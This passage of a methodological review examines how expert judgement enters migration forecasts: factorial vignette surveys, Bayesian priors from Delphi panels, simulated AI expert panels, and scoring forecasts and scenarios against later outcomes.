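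Sohst and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline without context, and suggest randomly assigning experts to different versions of a survey. Their study shows that experts who had been given scenarios still disagreed widely and were unsure of their answers, but it cannot show how much worse they would have done without the scenarios.

### Varying the features of a scenario

*Estimating Future Migration Flows Under Social and Environmental Scenarios* points out another limitation of the IOM and NIDI survey. Experts estimated the most immigration for a world of cooperation and widening economic gaps, but readers cannot tell which element of that scenario raised the figure. The 2022 study asked migration scholars to judge six drivers of migration separately, including technology and climate change, and how each would affect the other five. It found that some changes tend to go together,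 though the experts still judged the drivers one at a time.

A factorial survey varies several features at once and works out the effect of each afterwards. Boissonneault and Costa ran one for the QuantMig project. It covered migration from the Middle East and North Africa to Europe by 2030, compared with 2019. As Boissonneault and Costa (2023) explain in *Experts' assessments of migration scenarios*, they chose seven features of the future, each of which could go in two directions:

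$$2^7=128$$

This gave 128 possible short descriptions, called vignettes. One might describe a future in which the countries of origin become less stable and have fewer young people, while European immigration policy loosens. Another might describe a change in policy alone.

No expert could judge all 128 futures, so the researchers used a computer program to divide them into 32 sets of four. They also varied the order in which the features appeared. The website gave each new visitor whichever version had the fewest completed answers. The assignment was not quite random, but experts' opinions did not affect which futures they saw.

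After each vignette, the experts used a slider to estimate how family migration, work migration, refugee numbers and return migration would change, on a scale from a fifth of the 2019 level to five times it. They also judged how hard it would be to achieve the safe and orderly migration described in a 2018 United Nations agreement. Before any vignette, they estimated what would happen if existing trends continued, a question the IOM and NIDI survey did not include.

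Boissonneault and Costa contacted 419 people between November 2021 and January 2022 and asked many of them to forward the invitation. By February 2022, 138 experts had completed the survey, giving 552 judgements of vignettes. More than half of the experts were academics. Boissonneault and Costa had wanted many people from civil society, but that group and others outside universities and government together made up only 11 per cent.

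To separate the effects, they fitted a regression for each type of migration:

$$\log y = a + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_7x_7 + u + e$$

Here $y$ is an expert's estimate as a multiple of the 2019 level. Each $x$ is 1 if a feature goes in one direction and 0 if it goes in the other. The term $u$ allows for an expert who always gives high or low answers, and $e$ is whatever remains. Because the regression uses logarithms, each $b$ can be converted into a percentage difference between the two directions. The table shows these percentages.

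| Change by 2030 | Family | Work | Refugees | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *In the Middle East and North Africa* | | | | |
| More young people | +13 | +11 | +6 | −3 |
| More religious fundamentalism | +6 | +4 | +20 | −8 |
| Less political stability | +15 | +12 | +34 | −12 |
| Higher unemployment compared with Europe | +13 | +19 | +18 | −16 |
| *In Europe* | | | | |
| Faster ageing | +1 | +9 | 0 | 0 |
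| Public opinion more favourable to immigration | +12 | +12 | +1 | 0 |
| Less restrictive immigration policy | +16 | +16 | +9 | +1 |

Political instability had the largest effect, raising the estimated number of refugees by about a third. European policy and public opinion mattered much more for family and work migration than for refugees. Faster ageing in Europe, which almost every scenario workshop treats as important, had a clear effect only on work migration. The standard errors are about 3 per cent, so effects smaller than about 6 per cent could easily be due to chance.

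The effects multiply, so an analyst can put a number on any of the 128 futures. If all seven features go in the direction that discourages migration, the regression puts refugee numbers at 0.85 times the 2019 level. Adding political instability and higher unemployment gives

$$0.85 \times 1.34 \times 1.18 \approx 1.34$$

or about a third more refugees than in 2019. If all seven features encourage migration, the estimate is about 1.86 times the 2019 level for refugees and slightly more than double for work migration.

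This shows which part of a scenario produced the number, but only by simplifying. The published regression gives each feature the same percentage effect whatever the other features are, so a looser immigration policy raises work migration by 16 per cent whether unemployment in North Africa is high or low. The real effect of one feature may depend on the others, and the purpose of writing a narrative is to explore how. The data could be used to test for some of these interactions.

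The regression measures what changes experts' minds, which may differ from what makes people move. If migration specialists generally overrate political instability, the 34 per cent will reflect that error. The vignettes may also have encouraged experts to react to every feature, because each one was listed as something that had changed.

The content of the vignettes explains at most two-thirds to three-quarters of the variation in the answers. Boissonneault and Costa attribute that whole share to the vignettes, but it measures how much each expert's own four answers differ, as opposed to differences between experts. It therefore also includes any carelessness or inconsistency.

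The approach is also hard to extend. Potančoková and colleagues, who include both of the survey's designers, wanted to repeat the survey for other parts of the world, but found this impractical because of the expert time needed for every flow. Some experts also thought that a few numerical effects gave too simple a picture of migration. The team turned to simulating individuals instead.

### Panels simulated with AI

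When expert time is scarce, researchers may be tempted to replace the experts. Ross and Ross, one of whom works at Google, used Google's large language model Gemini 3 Flash Preview to run an entire scenario exercise on Germany's energy transition up to 2050. This single model played all the participants.

The simulated panel began as five experts on subjects such as energy policy, infrastructure and public behaviour, with instructions to argue and not to agree too quickly. They settled on 15 developments with three states each, then scored the effects of each development on the others. A full table of this size has 1,890 scores, and the panel also gave a confidence rating for each, which would take real people days.

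A program then generated 10,000 possible paths to 2050. It varied the scores at random, by more where the simulated experts were less confident, and added shocks along the way. The model chose four of these paths for closer comparison, this time playing ten stakeholders, including industry, trade unions, households and environmental groups. Finally, playing three modelling specialists, it turned the winning path into figures such as carbon prices.

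The study mainly compares these four paths. The simulated stakeholders scored each one from 1 to 5 on criteria such as feasibility, ambition and fairness, and the program averaged the scores using each stakeholder's own weights. The panel chose a path in which Germany gets close to net-zero emissions, uses little hydrogen and tightens its policy only in 2045. Ross and Ross had told the panel to prefer paths that reach net zero by 2050, so its choice of a path close to that target is weak evidence of what stakeholders want.

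The study did not compare its simulated panel with human experts filling in the same table, or with real trade unionists and householders ranking the same four paths. Readers therefore cannot tell whether real participants would have chosen the same 15 developments, given similar scores or disagreed about the same things.

The simulated disagreement may be narrower than a real one because the ten stakeholders could weight the criteria differently but had to agree on a single set of scores. In a real meeting, an energy company and a residents' group might disagree about whether a path is feasible at all, not just about how much feasibility matters. Ross and Ross suggest changing the mix of participants, for example by adding more campaign groups, to see how the outcome shifts. That would show how the language model simulates campaign groups, which may not match how real ones behave.

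*Scalable Delphi* (2026) applies the same idea to Delphi surveys, with a language model playing both the experts and the mediator who passes answers between them. The simulated experts differ because each is given a written description of a perspective, whereas human panelists differ because they have had different careers. Ross and Ross mention using several different models, which would help a little.

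Language models are trained on a great deal of published work by experts and stakeholders, so they may do well where the relevant knowledge is in print. A model might have raised the Kirkenes residents' objection to the portrayal of the Sami, because others have made similar criticisms elsewhere. It could not have reported how exhausted the displaced Ukrainians in Valencia were, because they first told researchers about it at the workshop.

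Simulated panels have practical advantages. Ross and Ross kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts, so anyone can look up the stated reason for a score, and few human workshops leave such a record. Researchers can also rerun the exercise with different assumptions in days rather than months, and a human expert can correct it at any stage. A small project that could not afford a workshop might use a simulated panel to produce a first table of scores for real participants to challenge.

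Researchers could test simulated panels by giving one the same list of developments as a human panel and comparing their scores. They could also have simulated experts answer the IOM and NIDI survey, in which half of the real experts' estimates of total immigration fell within a range of 1.3 million people. The simulated estimates should be about as spread out. If they agreed more closely, they would make the future look more certain than the specialists think it is. However, the survey results have been public since 2020, so a fair test would need a survey whose results are not in the model's training data.

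## Putting expert judgement inside a time-series model

The experts in the IOM and NIDI survey gave estimates separately from any time-series model, so past data could not correct them. Analysts can also use Bayesian statistics to include expert judgement in a time-series model. They express the judgement as a prior distribution and update it with the data using Bayes' theorem. The resulting posterior distribution combines both sources and supplies the forecast.

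### How a prior changes a forecast

Few migration specialists have an opinion about the autoregression's $\varphi$, the share of a gap from the long-run average that remains a year later, but an analyst can ask them how quickly they expect immigration to return to its usual level. Suppose immigration is 50,000 above that level, and the experts expect 35,000 of the excess to remain a year later. That implies a $\varphi$ of 0.70. If they are fairly sure that the remaining excess will be between 25,000 and 45,000, the prior has a standard deviation of about 0.10.

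Suppose also that a short series of past figures gives an estimate of 1.00, which would mean a random walk, with a standard error of 0.15. If both distributions are normal, each source counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation. The experts' precision is 100 and that of the data is about 44.4, so the posterior average is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.70 + 44.4 \times 1.00}{100 + 44.4} \approx 0.79$$

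With $\varphi$ fixed at 0.79, the standard deviation of the forecast ten years ahead is about 1.6 times a typical yearly shock, compared with about 3.2 times for a random walk. If a typical shock is 10,000 people, the experts have narrowed the 95 per cent interval from about 62,000 either side of the central path to about 32,000.

This gain is real only if the experts are right. Suppose they are wrong, and immigration follows a random walk that starts at 150,000. The analyst, who thinks the long-run average is 100,000, would publish a ten-year 95 per cent interval of about 73,000 to 137,000, but the chance that it would contain the actual figure is only about 33 per cent.

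The calculation does not show that the experts and the data disagree. The posterior standard deviation is 0.083, which is smaller than that of either source and would be the same if they had agreed. An analyst therefore has to compare the two before combining them, and ask why they differ.

Fixing $\varphi$ at 0.79 also leaves out some uncertainty, because the posterior still allows values from about 0.63 to 0.96. Over that range, the standard deviation of the ten-year-ahead forecast rises from about 1.3 to 2.7 times that of a single shock.

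The experts' influence shrinks as the data improve. If the standard error were 0.05 instead of 0.15, the posterior average would be 0.94 and the ten-year standard deviation about 2.5 times that of a single shock. Expert judgement therefore has the most influence when the series is short, which is also when mistakes in it are hardest to detect from the data.

### The forecasts for seven countries

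In *Bayesian forecasting of immigration to selected European countries by using expert knowledge* (2010), Bijak and Wiśniowski forecast immigration to seven European countries up to 2025. They did the work for IDEA, an EU-funded project from 2007 to 2009 that studied how countries in southern and eastern Europe were becoming destinations for migrants and compared them with countries that had received immigrants for longer.

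IDEA also wrote scenarios, but separately from its forecasting model. The work plan in the Centre of Migration Research's *Mediterranean and Eastern European Countries as new immigration destinations* has one package for qualitative scenarios and another for the model and its forecasts, and it combines the two only at the end, in the policy recommendations. The experts' knowledge entered the model through a survey.

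Bijak and Wiśniowski surveyed specialists on each country's migration in two Delphi rounds. They turned the answers into prior distributions and combined them with past immigration figures, choosing among several candidate models.

Bijak and Wiśniowski found that most of the migration series were non-stationary and barely predictable in the long run, largely regardless of what the experts had said. The expert input was still useful for describing the uncertainty of the forecasts, especially in the short term. They concluded that very long forecast horizons are inadequate for migration, which they called a serious challenge for population forecasts in general. Population forecasts often run for fifty years or more, and they all need a figure for migration.

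The finding that experts made little difference to the long run is consistent with the example above, in which they halved the interval. The experts in the example were confident that immigration returns to a stable average, and they had only weak data against them. Real specialists have less reason for such confidence because, as Bijak and colleagues pointed out in their later work on British migration, there is no single, robust theory of migration to base a forecast on.

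In a non-stationary series, yearly shocks accumulate even when the trend is known perfectly. A specialist may know that a new visa law takes effect next year, or that a large employer is recruiting abroad, and this can improve a forecast for a few years. It cannot account for a recession or war in year twelve that nobody expects. This is probably why the experts helped mainly in the short term.

The study tested a survey rather than a workshop, which limits what it can show about scenarios. The specialists did not meet to write narratives, and no employers or migrants took part to question their assumptions. Only quantities already in the model could affect the forecast, so an expert who thought a country was about to start recruiting care workers from a new region could express this only as a higher number. The study shows that specialists' estimates did not make most of the series predictable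 in the long run, but it did not test whether a workshop would have identified causes missing from the models.

### Forecasting a flow that nobody records

Forecasts have to rely much more on expert judgement when there are no data. Abel, Bijak and colleagues (2013), in *Forecasting environmental migration to the United Kingdom*, estimated how many people would move to Britain up to 2060 because of environmental change, such as drought or rising seas. Britain's immigration records do not count environmental migration as a separate category.

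The team surveyed 27 people. Eleven were demographers and migration specialists. The other 16 were stakeholders, mostly senior officials in British government departments and international organisations, who had taken part in a government study of migration and environmental change. In the first round, each person filled in a questionnaire alone, estimating total immigration in 2030 and 2060 and the share of it linked to the environment in 2010, 2030 and 2060. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 100. Findlay, McCollum and colleagues (2012) published a separate analysis of the answers in *A Delphi Survey of Immigration to the UK to 2060*.

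The panel met in London in March 2011 for the second round. The participants saw the combined results, argued about them and could then change their estimates. This was more like a workshop than an ordinary Delphi survey is, because people heard each other's reasons in person. But the participants were there to revise their estimates and wrote no scenarios.

The researchers had left "environmental migration" undefined in the first round to see how differently the experts understood it. In the second round they introduced a definition from the government study, which covered anyone who moved directly or indirectly because of environmental change. The estimates then moved somewhat closer together. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the discussion changed people's minds or whether everyone was now estimating the same thing. They could have avoided this problem by giving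 the definition first and asking for a second set of estimates before the discussion.

#### From the answers to a forecast

The team had annual figures for total immigration from 1975 onwards. They took logarithms so that the forecast could never fall below zero, then modelled the yearly changes in the logarithm, which are roughly percentage changes in immigration.

The researchers considered nine models, which used between zero and eight previous years of changes to predict the next one. In the simplest, each year's growth is an average rate plus a random shock, which makes the level of immigration a random walk with drift. The researchers had no reason to prefer one model, so they gave each a starting probability of one in nine and updated it with the data. The simplest model ended up with 58.5 per cent of the weight, the model using two previous years with 21.3 per cent, and the one using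 a single previous year with 16.1 per cent. The final forecast is a weighted average of all nine. This procedure favours simple models because a model with many parameters can fit chance variation in the past that will not recur.

The experts' estimates of total immigration entered the models through the average growth rate. The models estimate the past average from the data and take the prior distribution for the future average from the survey. The two averages would be about the same if the experts expected no change. In the worked example above, experts and data gave evidence about the same quantity, so each could correct the other. Here they apply to different periods, so data from before 2010 cannot show that the experts are wrong about later growth.

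Each expert contributed one normal distribution centred on their estimate, and the prior was an equally weighted mixture of these distributions. A mixture preserves disagreement, so if half the panel expects 300,000 immigrants and half expects 600,000, it has two peaks. A single curve centred on the average would peak at 450,000, which nobody proposed.

The width of each expert's distribution depended on how spread out the panel's estimates were and how confident that expert was, with greater confidence giving a narrower curve. If the width is inversely proportional to the square root of confidence, as the team's description implies, an expert who gave a confidence of 80 gets a standard deviation half as large as one who gave 20.

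The confidence scale made the survey easy for people without statistical training, but a score of 60 has no fixed meaning and does not imply a 60 per cent chance of anything. Some participants said they did not know where to place themselves, especially around the middle of the scale. The method can also badly understate uncertainty when experts agree. If all 27 had given the same estimate and a confidence of 10, the spread between their estimates would have been zero, and the calculation would have treated the estimate as certain despite their low confidence.

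The share of environmental migration came entirely from the experts. The team turned each answer into a distribution between 0 and 100 per cent, mixed the distributions and applied the result to the forecast of total immigration. The team assumed that the share changed linearly from 2010 to 2030 and from 2030 to 2060.

#### How wide the ranges were

The table gives the median forecasts and the 80 per cent intervals. One year in ten should fall above the interval and one in ten below it.

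| | Median, 2030 | Interval, 2030 | Median, 2060 | Interval, 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All immigration | 411,000 | 131,100 to 1.32 million | 332,000 | 64,000 to 1.75 million |
| Environmental immigration | 26,800 | 600 to 177,700 | 24,900 | 600 to 312,700 |

Total immigration in 2009 was 567,000, so the median path declines by about 1.5 per cent a year until 2030. The panel expected a small decline because it thought Britain would become less attractive than the emerging economies and would tighten its controls. One participant assumed that "British immigration policy will not allow in so many migrants".

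The top of the 2030 interval is about ten times the bottom for all immigration and about 300 times the bottom for environmental immigration. Most of the extra width comes from the experts' disagreement and doubt about the share, since the model for total immigration is the same in both rows.

Abel and colleagues conclude from the median that environmental migration to Britain will probably stay small, and that a continuous increase is unlikely. This contradicts environmentalists who have predicted mass movement to rich countries, but fits later research, which finds that most environmental migrants move short distances within their own country and that many people cannot move at all. The forecast is not independent evidence for that view, though, because more than half of the panel had taken part in the government study, which had already reached a similar conclusion. The second round also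 used that study's definition. A panel of climate scientists might have given higher shares, and the model would then have forecast more environmental migration.

The published intervals are wide but may still be too narrow. The team tried models with several variables, including economic ones, but left them out because their intervals were too wide to be useful. A wide interval can accurately describe what a modeller knows, so leaving out a model because its intervals are wide makes the future look more certain.

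Abel and colleagues judge their own forecasts useful for about ten years ahead. For longer horizons, they recommend adding other tools, such as scenarios. This agrees with what Bijak and Wiśniowski concluded for the seven countries.

#### Using a wide interval to make a decision

A wide interval can still help a planner who knows what mistakes would cost. Abel and colleagues describe a rule from statistical decision theory. If underestimating migration costs $x$ times as much as overestimating it by the same amount, and the cost grows in proportion to the error, the best figure to plan for is the one that migration has a probability of

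$$\frac{x}{x+1}$$

of staying below.

If both mistakes cost the same, $x$ is 1 and a housing ministry should plan for the median, 411,000 immigrants in 2030. If having too few homes costs three times as much as having too many, it should plan for roughly 750,000, assuming that the forecast has a regular shape. If it costs nine times as much, the ministry should plan for 1.32 million, which has a 90 per cent chance of being enough.

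Scenarios without probabilities cannot support this calculation. But the rule also requires an estimate of how bad each mistake would be, and people with practical experience may be better at judging that than at predicting immigration. A council's housing officer might not know how many people will come, but could explain what happened the last time there were too few homes.

### Asking experts about the data instead of the future

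Some uncertainty about migration concerns the past. Germany recorded 15,515 people arriving from Spain in 2007, while Spain recorded only 3,601 people leaving for Germany. Wiśniowski, Bijak and colleagues (2013), in *Utilising Expert Opinion to Improve the Measurement of International Migration in Europe*, asked experts to judge the errors in such figures. They used the answers to set priors in a model that estimates the true flows between 31 European countries from 2002 to 2008.

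The model treats each published figure as the true flow multiplied by four sources of distortion:

$$\text{reported} = \text{true} \times \text{duration} \times \text{undercount} \times \text{coverage} \times \text{random error}$$

The true flow follows the United Nations definition of a long-term migrant, someone who moves to another country for at least twelve months. Duration corrects for countries that use a different period. Undercount is the share of migrants the system records. Records are incomplete because many people do not tell the authorities when they leave. Coverage corrects for countries whose figures leave out groups such as students or refugees.

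The team surveyed eleven specialists in migration statistics in two anonymous online rounds. To keep the experts from becoming attached to one number, it asked for a range and how certain they were that the true value lay inside it. For undercount, the percentage of emigrants missing from the statistics, it asked them to imagine a country with a good population register, such as Sweden or Finland. The table shows four experts' answers on undercount.

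| Expert | First round | Certainty | Second round | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 to 50 | 75% | 30 to 50 | 75% |
| B | 4 to 8 | 5% | 4 to 8 | 5% |
| C | 80 to 95 | 50% | 50 to 75 | 75% |
| D | 5 to 20 | 75% | 50 to 90 | 90% |

Expert D moved from thinking that the statistics miss few emigrants to thinking that they miss most of them, and became more confident. Seeing other people's arguments may have changed D's mind, or D may have misread the question the first time. Some experts certainly did. One gave an upper limit of 1,000 per cent, apparently meaning that the true number could exceed the recorded one by ten times the recorded number. The team converted this into a share of migrants missed,

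$$1 - \frac{1}{1+10} \approx 0.91$$

or 91 per cent. It checked its interpretation with the experts concerned and made the question clearer in the second round.

Expert B's answer shows how the conversion into a prior can distort an opinion. Someone who knew nothing and thought every percentage equally likely would give a 4 per cent chance to the range from 4 to 8. Expert B gave it 5 per cent, so the resulting curve is almost flat, and its average is far above 8 per cent even though B named only low figures. B may have meant "about 6 per cent, but I am not very sure". If so, asking for a range that B was 75 per cent certain of would have captured the opinion much better.

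The team averaged the eleven curves with equal weights. After the second round, the combined prior implied that a good register captures about 56 per cent of emigrants and 72 per cent of immigrants, with standard deviations of 22 and 18 percentage points, down from 27 and 25 in the first round. The experts did not reach a consensus on migration to and from countries outside Europe. Some argued that authorities keep better records of non-EU citizens, but the definition also included people living in a country without permission, most of whom do not appear in the records.

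Wiśniowski and colleagues considered giving more weight to better experts. The best-known way is to test the experts first on questions whose answers the organisers know, but nobody knew the true values of these quantities. Forecasts of the distant future have the same problem, because the answers become known too late to help choose the experts.

These averages cannot explain the whole difference between the German and Spanish figures. The true flow would have been about 21,500 if Germany had captured 72 per cent of arrivals, but about 6,400 if Spain had captured 56 per cent of departures. Definitions, coverage and random error must account for the rest. The model therefore also depends on which country's system is more accurate. The researchers put German figures and Spanish immigration figures in a group of good registers, and Spanish emigration figures in a less reliable group.

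The experts estimated how many more migrants a country would count if it set the minimum stay at six months instead of twelve, and at three months instead of six. These effects multiply, so if the first change adds 20 per cent and the second adds 10 per cent, a country with a three-month minimum reports 32 per cent more migrants than one with a twelve-month minimum.

Coverage differs from country to country, so the team would have needed at least five experts for each of the 31 countries, or 155 in total. It decided this was impossible and estimated coverage from the data instead, except in the Nordic countries and the Netherlands, where it assumed that the figures covered everyone.

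Judging data is in some ways a more promising use of experts than predicting migration. A statistician who has worked with a population register for twenty years knows how it misses people, but has no such experience of future migration. These judgements also matter to forecasters because a change in a register's coverage can look like a change in migration. If a register always misses the same share of migrants, the yearly percentage changes are still correct. But if it improves from capturing 56 per cent to capturing 72 per cent, recorded immigration rises by about 29 per cent even if no more people move. An ordinary time-series model treats this rise as a shock and widens every later forecast interval.

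### How the forecasts compare with later migration

The seven-country forecasts ended in 2025. In that time, migration to the eastern European countries that IDEA studied changed a great deal. *Predicting a Migration Transition in Poland and its Implications for Population Ageing* (Fihel, Janicka and Okólski, 2023) describes how Czechia and Hungary began to attract many foreigners in the early 2000s, followed by Poland, Slovakia and Slovenia in the 2010s. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, refugees arrived in Poland, Czechia, Slovakia and the Baltic states in unprecedented numbers.

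A specialist surveyed before 2010 could have foreseen the first development, since rising wages and an ageing workforce had already turned Italy and Spain into countries of immigration. Few specialists would have included the second in an estimate for 2022. This supports Bijak and Wiśniowski's warning about long horizons, but it is much weaker evidence about the accuracy of their intervals, because even a correct 80 per cent interval should miss the outcome in one year out of five.

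Changes in measurement also make forecasts like these harder to check. An EU regulation of 2007 asked member states to report immigration on the twelve-month definition, and the figures would have jumped in a country that had previously counted only permanent settlers. Whether the refugees of 2022 count as immigrants depends on how long they stay and whether a country's statistics include them. A forecast made from the old series could miss the recorded figure partly because the statistics now count different people.

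Fihel and colleagues note that Poland has recorded more arrivals than departures in recent years, but they project that it will change from net emigration to net immigration only around 2030 to 2034. The records and the projection could be consistent if the official figures miss many of the Poles who leave, as the experts on data quality would expect.

Fihel and colleagues also say that existing projections did not predict Poland's change. They blame the habit of projecting net migration as a single figure instead of forecasting arrivals and departures separately, and name a forecast by Wiśniowski and others as an important exception. Their own projection covers four flows, the arrivals and departures of Poles and of foreigners. It relies on the experience of western European countries, where emigration gave way to immigration as birth rates fell and the population aged. Specialists can also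 contribute to a projection by supplying a theory of how a country changes, as here, although this projection gives a single path without probabilities.

The British forecast looks worse so far. An even decline in the median path would have brought it to about 460,000 immigrants in 2023. Britain's Office for National Statistics estimates that well over a million people arrived that year, close to the top of the range that Abel and colleagues gave for 2030. The office had by then largely replaced its passenger survey with administrative records, so the figures are not fully comparable, but a change of method cannot explain most of a gap this large.

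The panel had expected tighter controls to reduce immigration. Britain ended free movement for EU citizens, but it also loosened its rules for workers and students from elsewhere. The experts' reasoning about policy therefore pushed the forecast in the wrong direction. The forecast interval was wide, largely because past immigration had been volatile, so it still included values close to the actual outcome.

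## Checking scenarios and expert estimates against projections and outcomes

Abel and colleagues published an 80 per cent interval for British immigration in 2030, so in a few years evaluators can check whether the official figure falls inside it. They cannot check the PACES scenarios this way, because the scenarios do not include estimates of how likely each future is. Evaluators can still compare such scenarios with what happens, but they have to ask different questions and accept less precise answers.

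### What can be scored

When a model or an expert gives a single figure, the error is its distance from the outcome. An error of 20,000 people would be large for Slovenia and small for Germany, so forecasters often divide the average error by the average change from one period to the next in the past data. This gives the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\text{average absolute error of the forecasts}}{\text{average absolute change between periods in the past data}}$$

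The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the forecasts' average error by the average error that would have come from always assuming, in past years, that next year would be the same as this year. If immigration has typically changed by 10,000 a year and the forecasts are off by 25,000 on average, the MASE is 2.5.

Checking whether a forecaster's intervals are accurate takes more than one forecast. If a forecaster publishes ten independent 80 per cent intervals and seven contain the outcome, that is only weak evidence of a problem, since accurate intervals would do that badly or worse about a third of the time. With accurate intervals, five or fewer would contain the outcome only about 3 per cent of the time. Forecasts for ten countries in the same year are not independent, though, because one war or recession can cause errors in all of them.

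Coverage alone also rewards vague forecasters, who can catch every outcome by publishing enormous intervals. The interval score corrects for this by adding a penalty for each miss to the width of the interval:

$$\text{score}=\text{width}+\frac{2}{\alpha}\times\text{distance from the interval to the outcome}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the interval. It is 0.2 for an 80 per cent interval, so when an outcome falls outside it, each person by which it misses counts ten times. A lower score is better.

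None of this works for scenarios without probabilities. If they include numbers, an evaluator can check whether the outcome fell within their range. The evaluator can also check whether the writers had thought of the causes of the outcome, and scenarios can pass one check but fail the other.

### An invented example

Suppose that in 2015 a country receives 100,000 immigrants a year, and its government wants to know how many will arrive in 2025. A statistician fits a model, a panel of experts gives estimates, and workshop participants write four scenarios with a figure for each. The figures for 2025 are 40,000 immigrants in "Closed Gates", 80,000 in "Quiet Decline", 150,000 in "Care Boom" and 200,000 in "Open Region". In 2025, 160,000 people arrive.

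| | Central figure | Range | Error | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 100,000 | 70,000 to 130,000 (80%) | 60,000 | 360,000 |
| Experts | 120,000 | 100,000 to 140,000 (80%) | 40,000 | 240,000 |
| Workshop | None | 40,000 to 200,000 (no probability) | – | – |

The experts' estimate was closer than the model's, although both missed. The workshop's range contains the outcome, and "Care Boom" is only 10,000 away from it. But "Care Boom" describes hospitals recruiting nurses abroad, while the actual rise came from a war in a neighbouring country, and none of the four scenarios includes a war. A ministry that had prepared for "Care Boom" would have had plenty of language courses for nurses but no housing for refugees. A fifth scenario with a war and 300,000 arrivals would have been much more useful, even though its number would have been much further from the outcome.

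The workshop deserves some credit for a range that contained the outcome, because it asked the government to take seriously a figure that the model almost ruled out. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution, it gave only about a 1 in 200 chance to a figure of 160,000 or more. But a workshop could pass this test every time by writing one scenario with no immigrants and another with a million. An evaluator should therefore also look at the width of the range, and give most credit when the outcome lies inside the scenarios' range but outside a simple model's interval.

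### What 21 migration scenario studies had in common

Most migration scenarios are too recent to check against outcomes. *The Challenges of Immigration in the European Union* (Sohst, 2022) includes a systematic review of scenarios and forecasts for Europe, which Sohst first published in 2020 with Jasper Tjaden, Helga de Valk and Susanne Melde. They searched the literature in English between May and August 2019 and found 208 forecasts but only 21 scenario studies, all but one published in 2008 or later. Many of the studies look ahead to 2030.

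The team read 99 possible scenario studies in full and dropped 78 because their authors meant something else by "scenario". Of the 21 that remained, 11 had no direct input from outside participants, so at most ten could have come from a workshop. Only four fully disclosed who took part. International organisations and EU bodies produced almost half of the scenario studies, while academics produced about two-thirds of the forecasts.

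The review records which broad developments the writers used to structure their scenarios. Some studies used several.

| Development | Scenario studies |
|---|---|
| International cooperation and EU integration | 10 |
| Economy | 9 |
| Environment | 5 |
| Social development | 5 |
| Public opinion | 3 |
| Migration policy | 3 |

The team concludes that scenario writers see the first two as most important for migration, and the IOM and NIDI survey based its scenarios on the same two. The review did not test whether the writers were right. The team also rates the accuracy of forecasts as "low to middle" and that of scenarios as low, because scenarios do not attempt to predict. These ratings are general judgements, not measured results.

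Events since 2019 allow a first rough check. In 2020 the Covid-19 pandemic closed borders around the world, and in 2022 Russia's invasion drove millions of Ukrainians into the EU. Neither war nor disease is on the list. Individual scenarios may still have included them, since the counts cover only the developments that structured each set of scenarios. The list does include a collapse of international cooperation, which could cover the invasion, but that category is so broad that almost any crisis would fit it.

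Contradictory scenarios create a similar problem. A British government study in 2011 judged that environmental change was as likely to prevent migration as to cause it, while Goff, Zarin and Goodman concluded in 2012 that climate change would probably force millions of North Africans to move. Sohst and her co-authors see such contradictions as a natural result of exploring many futures. That is reasonable, but it also means that someone can nearly always find a scenario that fits the outcome.

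Scenario writers make some claims that can turn out false. Hansen wrote in a 2011 study that "the EU will almost certainly survive the next 30–50 years". The review criticises this as an unexamined assumption and points to Britain's vote to leave. But the EU has survived so far, so the claim has not failed. The criticism would be fair if Hansen had overlooked the chance that a member state might leave, but that is a separate question from whether the EU survives.

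Older expert surveys can be checked against more years of outcomes. Sohst reports that a 1997 Delphi survey by Dušan Drbohlav overestimated how many people would move from eastern to western Europe, but was largely right about how the regions would differ. In another Delphi survey, published in 2004, 15 Czech experts quickly agreed that the volume and direction of such migration would stay about the same as in the previous two or three years. The EU's eastern enlargement, which was highly predictable, took place that year, and migration from east to west soon rose sharply.

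### Expert estimates beside official projections

In section 4.5 of her thesis, Sohst compares the estimates from the IOM and NIDI survey with other forecasts for 2030. She added this comparison after the survey report came out in 2020.

| Source | What it measures | Figure for 2030, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, four scenarios | Total immigration | 2.35 to 2.79 |
| Eurostat, the EU's statistical office | Net migration, without Britain | 0.69 (low), 0.94 (main), 1.38 (high) |
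| United Nations | Net migration | 3.35 |

Sohst concludes that the experts' estimates lie between the two official projections and are broadly in line with them. She acknowledges that total immigration and net migration are different measures, but expects the conclusion to hold even if emigration is high.

The UN figure looks like a mistake. Total immigration in 2017 was 2.334 million, so even if nobody left, a net gain of 3.35 million a year would need far more arrivals than Europe had been receiving. The UN's 2019 projections gave net migration as five-year totals, and the note to the thesis table describes averaging the periods 2025 to 2030 and 2030 to 2035 but does not mention dividing by five. If 3.35 million is a five-year total, the UN projected a net gain of about 670,000 people a year, almost the same as Eurostat's low variant.

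The experts' estimates would then be above both projections instead of between them. They could still match the UN figure if 1.7 to 2.1 million people left each year, and Eurostat's main projection if 1.4 to 1.85 million did. The survey did not ask about emigration, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the experts expected more migration than the official forecasters.

Sohst also made three simple forecasts from the migration figures that the experts had seen. She fitted a time-series model and a straight line, then fitted the line again after smoothing out the peak of 2015 and 2016. In the main text, she describes the time-series model as one that returns to a stable average, but in the appendix she describes a random walk, which she says she preferred because the data are non-stationary. The two models would give intervals of different widths. Each forecast uses only about ten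 annual figures, half the usual minimum, and Sohst warns that the forecasts are unlikely to be reliable.

The experts' estimates and the simple forecasts were similar for total immigration and labour migration. They differed substantially for high-skilled migration, asylum applications and irregular border crossings, which are smaller and more volatile. Smoothing the 2015 and 2016 peak brought the simple forecasts closer to the experts' estimates, particularly for irregular crossings, which suggests that many experts had treated those years as exceptional.

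Agreement between two forecasts is weak evidence that either is accurate, especially when both start from the same chart. Disagreements are more informative because they show where the experts used knowledge beyond the past figures. It will be clearer after 2030 whether that knowledge was sound. Sohst points out that the estimates already miss the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and leaves open whether experts are more accurate than other methods.

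The survey will be hard to score even in 2030, because each estimate assumes one of four scenarios and an evaluator must first decide which one came about. For example, EU governments jointly gave Ukrainian refugees temporary protection in 2022, but they had spent years arguing about who should take in other asylum seekers. An evaluator could classify this record as cooperation or as countries acting alone. The researchers could have avoided this ambiguity by choosing measures in advance to tell the scenarios apart, such as the ratio of average incomes in Africa and the EU.

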